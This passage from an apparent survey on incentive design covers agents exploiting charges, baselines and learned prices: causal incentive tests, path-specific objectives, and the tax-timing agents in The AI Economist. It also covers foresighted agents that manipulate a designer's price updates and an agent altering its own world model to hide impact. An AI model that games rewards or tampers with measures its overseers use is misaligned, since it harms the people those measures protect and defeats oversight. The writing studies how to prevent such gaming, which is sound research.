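The example depends on particular numbers, but a designer can look for the underlying problem without them. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) describe a test in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*. The designer draws a causal diagram, with an arrow from each quantity to everything it directly affects, and marks the agent's decision and reward. The researchers prove that the agent can have an incentive to control a quantity only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to that quantity and on to the reward.

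In one example, a lecturer who wants good test results decides whether to put a lecture online. This decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so the lecturer may have an incentive to control attendance. Student illness also affects the results, but the lecturer has no incentive to control it because the decision does not affect illness.

Applying the test to baselines gives the following results:

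| Baseline | Path from the agent's decisions to the baseline |
|---|---|
| A fixed number or the starting state | None |
| The agent's own record | This month's action → this month's record → next month's baseline |
| Inaction since the start | None |
| Stepwise inaction | Earlier action → present situation → baseline for the next action |

The theorem covers a single decision. If the designer applies it only to the latest action, the stepwise baseline looks safe, because that action does not affect its own baseline. To find the path from an earlier action to a later baseline, the designer has to apply the theorem to the earlier action and treat the agent's later behaviour as given.

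The test also detects only incentives to change the quantity being tested. Interference and offsetting do not appear in the table because the agent moves the actual world closer to the baseline without changing the baseline.

*Agent Incentives* (2021) shows that if there is a path, at least one model with the same arrows contains the incentive, but a particular model may not. To check a particular case, the designer can calculate what the agent would earn if the baseline had the value it would have under another decision and everything else stayed the same. In the dependence example, the agent's best choice earns 45. If the baseline had the value it has when the agent shares its data, the same choice would earn 95 − 80 = 15. The two figures differ, so the agent has an incentive to control the baseline.

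This incentive depends on the reward and the agent's options, and does not establish why the agent acts as it does. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes such an incentive from an intention, which concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its policy, but the same pattern of arrows in a causal diagram shows where either is possible.

### Rewarding only some effects of an action

If an agent can gain reward through its effect on the baseline, a designer can train it on a reward that leaves that path out. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops this method for "delicate" parts of the world, which are hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as people's political beliefs. The designer calculates the reward for each action as if the delicate part had the value it would have had under a default action, so the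 agent earns nothing by changing it.

They illustrate this with a small simulated world in which an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns the agent a reward of 1. A short path earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. Under the path-specific objective, pushing is evaluated as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. The agent can still adapt to a change it didn't cause, so if the person ends up in the river for some other reason, it takes the short path.

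Farquhar and colleagues also trained small neural networks to recommend articles to simulated users, who became more interested in whatever they saw. Without the path-specific objective, training favoured networks that made users' tastes more predictable. Adding the objective reduced the drift in tastes over 100 runs and kept the recommendations about as accurate. Some drift continued, and even random recommendations caused some, so the networks could still change users' tastes as a side effect without an incentive to do so.

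The method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that an agent with no incentive to influence it is unlikely to do damage by accident. Farquhar and colleagues say stability is hard to prove.

In the dependence example, the designer would keep the baseline at 80 in the calculation, so dependence earns 15 and sharing earns 20. The designer should remove only the path through the baseline, because treating the companies' dependence itself as delicate and removing every path through it would also remove the real loss of 5 from the reward. The agent would then have no incentive to make the companies dependent, but also no incentive to avoid it.

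The method requires a lot of information. The designer needs a causal diagram of the situation, a sensible default action and some way to observe the delicate part. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone cannot determine these effects when they extend over more than one step. In those cases, the designer also needs a simulator or further assumptions about how the world works.

### Baselines that the agent cannot rig

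Another remedy makes the reward depend on an event whose probability the agent cannot change. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call such an event "unriggable". In their example, a robot gives wristbands to adults at the entrance to a concert and later serves drinks to people who have one. It gets a reward of 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband, loses 1 for each drink it serves to someone without a wristband, and loses 1 each time it asks for identification. A human checks 1% of the guests and deducts 1 if the robot wrongly gave or withheld a wristband.

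The robot does best by giving every guest a wristband. Even when a guest looks too young, the wristband lets the robot earn 1 from a drink, while the expected loss from the human check is less than 0.01.

Armstrong and O'Rourke instead make the reward for drinks depend on whether the guest would have received a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identification. This condition holds for all adults and no one else, whatever the robot does. They prove that the robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes to be adults. Checking everyone works as the default policy because it correctly identifies who is old enough to drink, even though it would annoy the guests and earn the robot less than its new policy does.

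A designer can calculate the baseline for a charge from a default policy that begins before the agent's first action. The inaction baseline is one example, with "do nothing" as the default. Nothing the agent does later can change this baseline, so the agent can't gain by making others depend on it.

However, the reward no longer depends on the real event. Suppose a guard at the concert takes away an adult's wristband because the guest is already drunk. The robot still earns 1 for serving that guest, because the guest would have received a wristband under the default policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that this approach is unsuitable when people want to use the event to control the agent. Similarly, if the designer of a charge had calculated the baseline from the day before the agent arrived, residents would not change it by agreeing to accept more noise.

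The calculation also has to be secure. Naiff and Goel note that impact penalties generally rely on the agent's own model of the world, which gives the agent an incentive to alter that model to make its own effects appear small. This would be tampering, which an unriggable definition of the baseline does not prevent.

A baseline that starts before the agent's first action also becomes harder to estimate as time passes. If the agent had never existed, the companies in the example would have hired different people and bought different vans after a few years, and small early differences could have grown into large ones. Lindner and colleagues warn that when small actions have large, unpredictable consequences, a strong impact penalty can stop an agent from doing anything, while a weak one may allow real damage. A designer who restarts the calculation from the present each month gets a more accurate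 forecast, but the agent has had a month to change the forecast's starting point.

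## Exploiting a charge set at the wrong rate

A designer can measure all the harm, use a baseline that the agent cannot move, and still set the wrong price. If the price is too low everywhere, the agent does too much harm. Suppose the delivery agent pays 3 for each trip that does harm worth 4. It then makes trips worth between 3 and 4, which it should drop, and each one lowers total welfare by less than 1. The agent cannot exploit this error any further, because the charge for a given harm never changes.

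The agent has more ways to exploit a charge that varies in ways that the harm does not. If the charge is lower in some months, for large batches, or for some forms of harm, the agent can reduce it by changing the timing, batch size or form of the harm, which may make the harm worse. The extreme case is a harm that carries no charge because nobody sees it, but agents can exploit uneven charges even when the sensors are perfect.

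### A lower rate for large quantities

Suppose the designer charges the delivery company 4 for each of the first ten units of noise in a month and 2 for each unit after that. A little noise hardly bothers the residents, but a lot keeps them awake, so suppose also that the damage in a month is 0.4 times the square of the number of units. The company's work will make 20 units of noise over two months.

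| Units in first month | Units in second month | Total charge | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| 15 | 5 | 70 | 100 |
| 20 | 0 | 60 | 160 |

If the agent spreads the work evenly, the charge equals the damage and the rate looks right. But the agent pays 20 less if it puts all the work into one month, which doubles the damage. It would do this even if overtime cost up to 20.

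The designer matched the average price to the average damage at ten units and ignored the damage from one more unit. The eleventh unit in a month does damage of 8.4, but the agent pays only 2 for it.

More generally, when the rate for each further unit falls as the monthly quantity rises, an agent with a fixed total pays less by alternating between high and low months. When the rate rises, the agent pays less by spreading the total evenly, and when the rate is flat, timing doesn't change the bill. This follows from Jensen's inequality, so it holds for taxes on income as well as charges for harm.

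A rate that depends on when a trip happens is even easier to exploit. Suppose the company makes 100 trips, half by day and half by night, and each does harm worth 4. The designer charges 5 per trip by day and 3 by night, so the total charge is 400, the same as the harm. If moving a trip to the night costs the company 1, the agent moves all 50 day trips. The charge falls to 300, but the harm stays at 400, and the company has spent 50 on moving trips without reducing the harm.

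### Trained agents that timed their income

The best evidence that trained agents learn to do this comes from a study of an income tax, not a charge for harm. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) trained four agents in a simulated economy to collect wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses. Each house earned the least skilled agent 11.3 coins and the most skilled one 22.2. An agent's reward rose with the coins it had, though each extra coin added less, and fell with the work it did.

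Each run of the game lasted 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax periods. At the start of a period, a planner set a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. At the end, each of the four agents paid tax on its income for that period, and the planner divided the revenue equally among them. The planner was also a learning agent, and its reward was total income multiplied by a measure of equality. It could see the agents' coins and materials but not their skills.

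The agents learned to alternate between periods of high and low income, which lowered their average tax rate. One chart shows an example run in which the most skilled agent's income swings widely from period to period, and the agent pays less total tax than if it had earned its average income in every period.

This happened because tax rates fell at higher incomes. For example, suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins earned in a period and 20% on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 in each of two periods pays 100 in tax. If it earns 200 in one period and nothing in the other, it pays 50 + 20 = 70, which saves it 30. The four agents split the revenue equally, so the agent's own share falls by 7.5 and it gains 22.5 at the expense of the other three.

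Zheng and colleagues saw this behaviour under the planner's taxes and under a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which mostly set lower rates for higher incomes in this simulation. They attribute it to "lower top tax rates". That explanation fits the Saez taxes better than the planner's, because on average the planner set a higher rate than the alternatives on incomes above about 510 coins. The planner's rates were low between about 160 and 510 coins, so an agent could save tax by moving income into that range.

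This kind of timing was easier in the game than it would be for most people. Working hard for one period and resting for the next took no more total effort than working steadily, because the effort each type of action required never changed. The agents also had no bills to pay during a period of low income. On the other hand, nobody told them that timing could save tax, and they discovered it from their rewards.

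Two later versions of *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021, 2022) report the same behaviour. Both add a chart of the tax saved across all the runs analysed, so the evidence now comes from more than one example. The 2022 version distinguishes this "tax gaming" from tax evasion, since the agents could not hide income from the planner. In the terms used here, the agents gamed the tax without tampering with it.

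Both later versions also report that the agents did not game a tax modelled on the US federal income tax, whose rates rise with income. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measure of gaming is the tax saved compared with earning the same average income every year, and uneven income can never save tax when rates only rise. The measure would show no gaming under the US schedule even if the agents' incomes swung as much as they did under the other tax. Comparing how much incomes varied under the two taxes would be a better test of whether the agents were responding to the rates.

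### Whether the planner stayed effective

Zheng and colleagues found that the planner remained effective despite the gaming. In the 2020 experiments, equality multiplied by total income was 16% higher under the planner than under the Saez formula, the next best option. Compared with no tax, equality was 47% higher and total income 11% lower.

This result compares the planner's tax with other taxes, not with the same tax on agents that could not time their income, so it does not show that the gaming was harmless. In the 2022 version, Zheng and colleagues report that the planner lost more revenue as gaming increased, although it still collected the most overall. Because the planner trained alongside the agents, it could choose rates that worked well despite their gaming, so a tax that agents can game may still be better than one they cannot. In one of six versions of the simulated economy,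 however, the planner's lead over the US schedule on equality multiplied by income was not statistically significant.

The result is less reassuring for a charge on harm. An agent that moves income from one period to another mainly reduces what the others receive from the tax, but the delivery agent doubles the damage itself when it moves all its noise into one month.

### Language-model workers

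In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in which a language model, Llama 3.1, played both the planner and up to 100 workers. The workers had biographies based on US census data. They learned from records of earlier results in their prompts, and the model itself did not change. At each step they chose how many hours to work. The planner kept its tax rates fixed for a "tax year" of 128 steps, long enough for the workers to adapt.

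Workers in Karten and colleagues' experiment had no reason to shift income between periods, and the paper does not report that they did. The tax applied to each step's income separately, and a worker's reward for that step depended on its income after tax and the hours it worked. Workers could not save coins for later. A worker therefore could not do better by mixing long and short hours than by working the best hours for a single step every time. The experiment does not show whether language models would time their income if they could gain by it.

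### Rates that remove the gain from timing

With a flat charge of 4 per unit of noise, the agent can't reduce what the company pays in noise charges by concentrating the noise, because the charge for 20 units is 80 however the agent divides them. But the flat charge doesn't discourage concentration either. If doing all the work in one month saves the company 1 in fuel, the agent will do it, even though the damage rises by 80. A charge on the year's total noise has the same weakness.

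The designer can instead set the charge equal to the damage, 0.4 times the square of the quantity. A company then pays 80 if it spreads the noise out and 160 if it concentrates it. To do this, the designer must know the damage at every quantity, not just the usual one. This charge also rewards a company for splitting its account, since 20 units in one month cost only 80 if the company registers half of them under a second name. Falling rates reward companies for pooling their accounts, and only a flat rate gives them no reason to split or pool.

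A simpler schedule might charge 4 for each of the first ten units and 12 for each of the next ten. The total charge then equals the damage at 10 and at 20 units, but not in between. If each unit of noise is worth 6 to the company, the best quantity is 7.5, where one more unit does 6 of damage. Under this schedule, the agent makes 10 units, 2.5 more than is best. The extra noise is worth 15 but does 17.5 of damage, a net loss of 2.5 a month.

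Rising rates are not always right, because the rate should match the harm each addition causes, which can fall as well as rise. In the earlier example of two vans at night, either van alone wakes the residents, a harm of 6, and a second van adds nothing. A charge of 2 for the first van and 4 for the second would lead an owner of both vans to send them on different nights, which costs 4 instead of 6 but wakes the residents twice. The correct charge is 6 for the first van each night and nothing for the second.

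Even the correct curve can charge too little for noise made on both sides of the boundary between periods. Suppose the company makes ten units of noise on the last day of January and ten on the first day of February. The designer charges 80 in total, but if the residents suffer as much as they would from 20 units in one month, the damage is 160. The designer can instead base each day's charge on the noise in the previous 30 days, but the bill is then harder to calculate, and the agent has to learn how today's noise affects later charges.

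### Two harms at the wrong relative price

Suppose the company can use a light van or a soundproofed one. The soundproofed van is quieter but heavier, so it burns more fuel. Each unit of noise and each unit of fumes does harm worth 1. The designer correctly charges 1 for fumes but charges 2 for noise.

| Van | Noise | Fumes | Harm | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 4 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Soundproofed | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

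If the vans cost the same to run, the agent picks the soundproofed one, which saves it 1 in charges and raises the harm by 1. Neither charge is too low, but the agent pays less for the more harmful van.

If a trade adds a units of fumes for each unit of noise it removes and costs the company nothing else, the agent gains but total harm rises when:

harm per unit of noise ÷ harm per unit of fumes < a < price of noise ÷ price of fumes

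In the example, this covers every trade that adds between 1 and 2 units of fumes for each unit of noise removed, including switching vans, which adds 1.5. If the designer had instead set the charge for noise too low, the agent would have turned down some trades that reduce total harm. These results come from arithmetic rather than experiments.

The designer can remove this incentive by making the same proportional error in both prices. If both prices are 2, the charge is 10 for the light van and 12 for the soundproofed one, and the agent picks the light van. But the agent then drops any trip worth less than 10, although the harm is only 5. A trip worth 9 would have raised total welfare by 4. The designer gives up some worthwhile trips in return for a better choice of van.

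The designer could also limit the fumes from each van. A limit of 3 units would rule out the soundproofed van whatever the charge for noise. But it would also rule out a van with no noise and 4 units of fumes, which does less harm than either of the others. A limit is therefore more useful when the designer suspects that the prices are badly wrong but cannot tell by how much.

### Making waste gas in order to destroy it

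Carbon markets also set relative prices between harms, because they convert amounts of each greenhouse gas into equivalent amounts of carbon dioxide. A company could earn thousands of credits for each tonne it destroyed of two industrial gases, HFC-23 and sulfur hexafluoride, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. HFC-23 is a by-product of making a refrigerant. Both gases trap so much heat that the credits could be worth more than the cost of destroying the gas.

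Suppose releasing a unit of waste gas does harm worth 10. A factory can destroy the unit for 1 and earns a credit worth 10 for doing so. If the factory can also produce an extra unit of waste for 2, it gains 10 − 1 − 2 = 7 by making a unit and then destroying it. The factory releases no more gas than before, but the credit lets its buyer emit gas that does harm worth 10 elsewhere. The credit is a fair price for destroying waste that would have existed anyway, but it is much too high for waste the factory makes only to destroy.

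Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss studied Russian chemical plants that earned credits through Joint Implementation, a scheme under the Kyoto climate treaty. Scientific American reports that they found a dramatic increase in waste gas between 2008, when the credits began, and 2013. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) adds that output of the plants' main product did not rise correspondingly, so business growth does not explain the extra waste. The credits could be worth more than the cost of making that product. This evidence is about firms, and the change in their production matches the incentive.

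The Stockholm Environment Institute, where Kollmuss was an associate, also examined Joint Implementation as a whole. In the institute's *Joint implementation undermined global climate ambition study finds*, she says that poor projects may have undermined the European Union's emissions target by about 400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. That is about a third of the cuts required from the EU's carbon market between 2013 and 2020. The estimate covers all types of project, so it does not show how much of the damage came from waste gas projects.

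Evidence from another scheme, the Clean Development Mechanism, which gave credits for projects in developing countries, is less alarming. In *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) agree that some HFC-23 plants received too many credits, but estimate that plants received too few for other reductions, which nearly made up for the excess. On average, these projects therefore had little effect on net emissions. This is consistent with the Russian findings, because both schemes can give plants an incentive to make waste, while the total effect depends on how each scheme calculates its credits.

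A designer can remove the incentive by paying less than the cost of making and destroying a unit, which is 3 in the example. But a factory that has to spend 5 to destroy a unit would then release it, even though destroying it would prevent harm worth 10. A single low payment therefore works best when all factories have similar costs, and the designer has to know them.

The designer can also keep the credit at 10 but limit the amount of waste that earns it, for example to a fixed amount per tonne of product. Waste above the limit earns nothing, so the factory has no reason to make more, but it also has no reason to destroy any excess it does make. Below the limit, the factory loses 9 for each unit of waste it prevents instead of destroying, so it will adopt a cleaner process only if the process saves it more than 9 per unit.

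A charge of 10 on each unit released avoids all of these problems. The factory destroys its waste for 1 per unit, or prevents it if that is cheaper, and making extra waste only adds to its costs. But a charge requires the power to make the factory pay. A factory that can release its waste for free has no reason to join a voluntary scheme that charges it.

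## Influencing a price that the designer is still learning

A designer who sets the wrong price can correct it after seeing how agents respond. Many designers have to find the price this way, because the right price depends on the best level of activity, which they don't know in advance. But an agent that can predict the correction has a reason to behave differently while the designer is watching.

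### A price that follows the harm

Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design*, propose a simple rule for adjusting the price, and Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, develop it further. Each agent pays a price per unit of its activity, x. After each round, the designer moves the price part of the way towards the harm that one more unit would now do to others:

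new price = (1 − β) × old price + β × e(x)

Here e(x) is the marginal cost to everyone minus the marginal cost to the agent, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how far the price moves.

Suppose an agent runs a factory. An output of x earns it 10x − x²/2 before any charge and does x²/2 of damage to the neighbours, so the marginal damage, the damage from one more unit, is about x. At a price of p per unit, the agent earns most by producing 10 − p. If the price is 4, it produces 6 and the marginal damage is 6, which is more than the price, so the designer raises the price. At a price of 5, it produces 5 and the marginal damage is also 5, so the designer keeps the price there. This output is the best one because the last unit earns the factory as much as the damage it does to the neighbours.

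Maheshwari and colleagues prove that the price can settle only at a level that minimises total cost. When it settles, the price equals e(x) and each agent is making its best move given the prices and the other agents' moves. Each agent's own marginal cost plus the price then equals the marginal cost to everyone, so the agents weigh the same costs as a planner would. The proof assumes that any set of prices leads to exactly one set of best moves, which changes smoothly with the prices, and that total cost has a single lowest point. Other methods move the price in whatever direction seems to lower total cost, and these can stop at the wrong price. In an example with two roads, nearly all the prices at which such a method stops fail to minimise congestion.

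The price reaches its resting point only if two further conditions hold. The agents' learning would have to settle on their best moves if the price were fixed, and the price must change more slowly than the agents' behaviour. For example, in round k the agents might move a fraction 1/k^0.6 of the way to their new choice, while the price moves 1/k of the way to its new value. In round 100, the agents move 6.3% of the way and the price moves 1% of the way. By round 10,000, the agents move 0.4% of the way and the price 0.01%.

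Finally, the price must drift towards its resting point when agents respond to it immediately. In the factory example, the drift is (10 − p) − p = 10 − 2p, which is positive below 5 and negative above it, so the price approaches 5 from any starting point. With many agents, the price may not converge, because raising one agent's price also changes what the others do. Maheshwari and colleagues give conditions under which the price converges from any starting point in games where each agent's cost depends on a weighted sum of its neighbours' actions. For road tolls, they prove convergence only from starting prices near the resting point.

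The rule requires the designer to measure marginal harm at the agents' current behaviour, but not to know how the agents learn or what every possible output is worth to them. A toll authority, for instance, needs to know the traffic on each road and the rate at which delays grow with traffic. The rule therefore suits a designer who can measure harm as it happens but cannot predict how agents will respond to a price.

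The theorems in both papers are about simplified learners, whose next move depends only on the current moves and prices. The 2022 paper argues that slow updates let agents treat the price as approximately static, but neither paper's theorems cover an agent that foresees how its own behaviour will change the price.

### An agent that foresees the next price

Suppose the factory operates for two periods. The price is 4 in the first period. In the second, it is the average of 4 and the first period's marginal damage, which is the rule above with β = 1/2. A myopic agent maximises its earnings in each period separately, and a foresighted agent maximises its total earnings over both.

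| | First output | Second price | Second output | Agent's earnings | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic agent | 6 | 5 | 5 | 30.5 | 49 |
| Foresighted agent | 2.67 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 34.7 | 41.8 |

Total welfare is the factory's earnings before the charge, minus the damage, and its maximum over two periods is 50. Welfare with the myopic agent comes close to this, because the rule reaches the right price after one step.

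For the foresighted agent, each unit of output in the first period raises the second price by half a unit, and the agent pays that increase on everything it produces in the second period. It therefore stops expanding when another unit would earn it half its second-period output:

10 − x₁ − 4 = x₂/2, where x₂ = 10 − (4 + x₁)/2

The solution is x₁ = 2.67 and x₂ = 6.67. An agent that follows it gets 5.6 less than the myopic agent in the first period and 9.7 more in the second.

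The foresighted agent does less damage in total, 25.8 instead of 30.5, but its bill falls much further, from 49 to 32.9, so most of the saving comes from gaming the charge. Welfare falls because the factory gives up valuable output in the first period and in the second period makes units that do more damage than they are worth.

With more than two periods, a foresighted agent that values all periods equally also starts at 2.67. It then produces 3.33 in every period until the last, which keeps the price at 3.33, and jumps to 6.67 in the last period, when there is no later price to influence. In the middle periods the factory produces too little, and welfare is 22.2 per period instead of 25. The price settles at the wrong level because the agent violates the theorem's assumption that it makes its best one-period response, which would be 6.67 at a price of 3.33.

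Slower updates help only if the agent cares less about the future than the present. If it values each period's earnings at 90% of the previous period's, its output settles at about 3.55 with β = 1/2 and about 4.80 with β = 0.01, close to the ideal of 5. But an agent that values all periods equally and operates for long enough settles near 3.33 at either speed, because when the price updates more slowly, each unit of output also affects it for longer. In Maheshwari and colleagues' rule, the updates shrink towards zero, so an agent that discounts the future should gradually lose its reason to keep its output below the ideal.

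The agent's size matters too. One driver among thousands cannot noticeably change a toll, so the driver gains nothing from foresight. A company that routes a large share of the traffic is in the same position as the factory.

### The ratchet effect

Economists call this kind of restraint the ratchet effect. A manager who shows that a factory can produce more this year may face a higher target next year, so the manager holds output back. Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole analysed the problem in 1985. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes their model as a two-stage relationship in which the agent underproduces to avoid a demanding schedule later, and attributes the effect to the designer's inability to commit to how it will use what it learns.

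Commitment alone, however, does not stop the agent from holding back. In the factory example, the designer announces the rule and keeps to it, but the agent still produces less because the rule itself penalizes high output. The designer would do better by promising to ignore what it learns. If the price stays at 4 in both periods, the agent produces 6 each time and total welfare is 48, compared with 41.8 under the learned price. When the agent is foresighted, any fixed price between about 3 and 7 gives higher welfare than the learned price, although the right price is 5. When the agent is myopic, the learned price is better than a fixed price of 4.

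A similar result holds for a seller who tries to learn what a buyer will pay. Suppose a buyer values an item at either 10 or 4, with equal probability, and can buy one in each of two rounds. The seller could charge 10 in both rounds and earn 10 on average. It could also charge 10 in the first round and, if the buyer refuses, cut the price to 4 in the second. If the buyer considers only the current round, the seller then earns 12 on average. But a buyer who values the item at 10 and plans ahead refuses the first offer and gets the item for 4 in the second round, so the seller earns only 4 whichever value the buyer has.

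The seller would have to lower its first price to 4 for the foresighted buyer to accept it. If the seller then charged 10 after a purchase and 4 after a refusal, it would earn at most 9. Albert and colleagues call the general result the "No Learning Theorem": when a single buyer has a fixed private value, thinks ahead and is patient, no pricing policy that learns from the buyer can earn more than the best fixed price.

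Albert and colleagues also show that this result is unusual. They study a wider class of games, whose applications include road tolls, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower with private information responds. If the payoffs are random, the probability that the leader can profit from learning approaches one as the number of possible follower types grows. This holds even against a fully strategic follower that values the future as much as the leader does. Finding the best policy is computationally hard in general, but in their simulations a simpler policy that learns only in the first few rounds did almost as well.

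Neither theorem shows what happens when the designer charges for harm. The seller in the "No Learning Theorem" wants to maximize revenue, while the designer of a charge wants to maximize total welfare. The payoffs in a real charging scheme are also not random, so a result about most random games may not apply to a particular road or factory.

### Misreporting to one's own agent

A designer who deals only with agents that learn from the current round may still face manipulation, because the agents' owners can look ahead. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) study people who enter their costs or values into learning agents, which then play a game repeatedly on their behalf. They prove that entering true figures is often not a person's best choice, even though each agent performs well according to the figures it receives.

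In one of their examples, two firms sell the same product, and the market price is 1 minus their total output. Each firm's true cost per unit is 1/2. If both firms tell their agents the truth, each produces 1/6 and earns 1/36. If one firm instead tells its agent that its cost is 3/8, the agent produces 1/4. The rival's agent learns to cut its output to 1/8, and the firm that lied earns 1/32, or 12.5% more than if it had told the truth. The lie makes the firm's own agent produce too much, but the firm gains more from the rival's lower output than it loses by overproducing.

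When both firms misreport, both lose. Each firm's best report, given the other's, is 2/5. Each agent then produces 1/5, and each firm earns only 1/50. Buyers get a lower price, so misreporting does not always hurt people outside the game.

The general theorem concerns two-player games in which one player has a dominant strategy, meaning a move that is best whatever the other player does. If this player could gain by committing to a different move first and letting the other respond, it can also gain by giving its learning agent false figures, provided the agent accepts a wide enough range of them. The theorem holds for any learning method that keeps regret low, where regret is how much more the agent would have earned by sticking to the best single choice.

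The same idea works against a designer's price rule. In the factory example, suppose the owner tells a myopic agent that output earns 6.67x − x²/2 instead of 10x − x²/2. The agent produces 2.67 in the first period and 3.33 in every later one. A foresighted agent would produce the same amounts, except for the jump at the end. A designer who checks only that the agent's training ignores the future would miss this manipulation, because the owner does the planning.

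### Limiting how much the agent can distort

In *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026) ask how much a designer loses when the agent can distort its behaviour only to a limited extent. The agent in their model has a private characteristic, which the designer estimates from noisy observations of its behaviour. The designer announces in advance how it will calculate the estimate. The agent prefers an estimate that differs from the true value, so it can give up some reward now to push later estimates in its favour.

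The limit on manipulation is a budget for the whole period. It restricts the expected sum of the squared gaps between what the agent does and what a myopic agent would do. The designer's regret is its total extra cost compared with knowing the private characteristic from the start. Güçlü and colleagues prove that, over T rounds, the best guarantee a designer can have grows as follows:

| Growth of the manipulation budget | Growth of the designer's regret |
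|---|---|
| Zero, or no faster than log T | log T |
| √T | √T |
| T | T |

In the last row, the average loss per round never disappears, however long the designer learns. In the other rows, it shrinks towards zero.

The proof relies on the fact that if the designer could reliably tell apart two agents with similar characteristics, one of them would gain by shifting its actions slightly to copy the other. The designer achieves the best possible growth rate with a simple average of past observations, corrected for the effect of its own earlier estimates, and does not need to know the size of the budget.

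The guarantee is useful only if the budget stays small. In the factory example, the foresighted agent produces 3.33 when a myopic agent facing the same price would produce 6.67. This gap persists in almost every period, so the total manipulation grows in proportion to T. The factory model differs from Güçlü and colleagues' model, but it shows why a designer cannot assume that manipulation will fade. A limit is more plausible if the agent cares little about the distant future and each new observation has less influence than the last, as in Muthirayan and Khargonekar's scheme for learning electricity baselines.

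Güçlü and colleagues also give an example in which manipulation helps the designer. A poor learning rule produces an average estimate of only 46% of the true value, while the agent wants an estimate three times the true value. A little manipulation raises the estimate to about 48%. This reduces the designer's average loss by only about 0.3%, and with a larger budget the loss rises by almost 6%. Correcting the learning rule would be a better remedy.

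All of this is theoretical and assumes a single agent with quadratic costs. The designer minimises its own cost, which may differ from the cost to society.

### Polling agents with decoy signals

A designer can also ask agents for the information it needs. In *Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents*, Zhang, Parasnis and Amin (2026) consider a planner that sets the same prices for everyone in a network, such as subsidies for different kinds of research. Each firm's work benefits the firms connected to it, so the externality is positive. The best subsidies depend on the firms' private technologies and their positions in the network.

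In each round, the planner picks a firm at random and follows two short random paths through its neighbours. It asks that firm and the firms at the ends of the paths about their preferences, then adjusts the prices slightly. A firm has a reason to misreport because higher subsidies for its preferred activities raise its profit. But whether it should overstate or understate its preferences depends on the rest of the network, which it cannot see.

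The planner uses this uncertainty by sending the firm several descriptions of the network paths before asking for a report, and telling it that only one is genuine. Overstating looks harmful under at least one description, and understating under at least one. A firm that judges each report by its worst possible outcome therefore does best by staying close to the truth. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error in its report is at most proportional to the size of the price adjustment. The resulting error in the price is proportional to the square of that size, which is small enough not to slow the planner's learning.

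The theorem assumes that the firm can only scale its whole report up or down, within known limits, and that it treats all the descriptions as possible. Zhang and colleagues also simulated firms that reason this way. They compared carefully designed decoys with random decoys and with no decoys, and report that the results confirm that the method resists manipulation.

The assumption about worst cases fits ordinary reinforcement learning poorly, because training usually maximises average reward. An agent that answered many polls could learn which misreports raise its reward on average. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a firm that averages over the descriptions understates its preference, and an optimistic firm overstates it. Zhang and colleagues propose audits for agents that try to sabotage the system. For agents that maximise their expected payoff, they propose payments like those of Groves,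 which require the planner to collect money after each report.

### Bargaining between learners

The designer can leave the price to the parties. Coase's argument for bargaining normally assumes that both sides know what every outcome is worth to them. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, an upstream player repeatedly chooses among several actions that affect a downstream player, as a factory affects a fishery further down a river. Both players have to learn the value of each action by trying it.

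Without payments, the upstream player learns to choose what is best for itself. If this differs from what is best for the two players together, the total loss of welfare grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The downstream player can still suffer the harm even if it learns to respond perfectly.

When payments are allowed, the downstream player can offer the upstream player money to take a particular action. Scheid and colleagues propose a two-stage method called BELGIC, which first searches for the smallest payment that persuades the upstream player to take each action. For example, suppose residents want a company to drop a night trip that is worth 3 to the company and does 4 of harm. They offer 2 on each of several nights, and the company mostly refuses. They then offer 3.5, which it mostly accepts, and 2.75, which it refuses. Each offer halves the range of possible values for the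 smallest payment, so the offers close in on 3. In the second stage, the downstream player subtracts the payment for each action from the benefit it gets from that action, and uses an ordinary learning algorithm to find the best deal.

Scheid and colleagues prove that the average loss of welfare then shrinks towards zero. When both sides use a standard learning algorithm, the total loss over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the average loss takes about 16 times as many rounds. In their simulation, which had ten possible output levels and ran for five million rounds, the upstream firm's own best output was 5 and the best output for the two firms together was 8. The firms moved to 8 only when they could make payments.

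This guarantee requires the upstream player to keep its regret low in every batch of rounds with constant payments, so it must soon accept an offer that is better than its alternatives. A foresighted company would break this condition. If it refused everything below 3.9 while the residents were searching, they would learn to pay 3.9 to stop a trip worth 3 to the company. Total welfare would be the same because the trip would still stop, but the company would take almost all of the gain. If it held out for 5, the residents would be better off tolerating the noise, and the harmful trip would go ahead.

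### Learned prices in a simulated fishery

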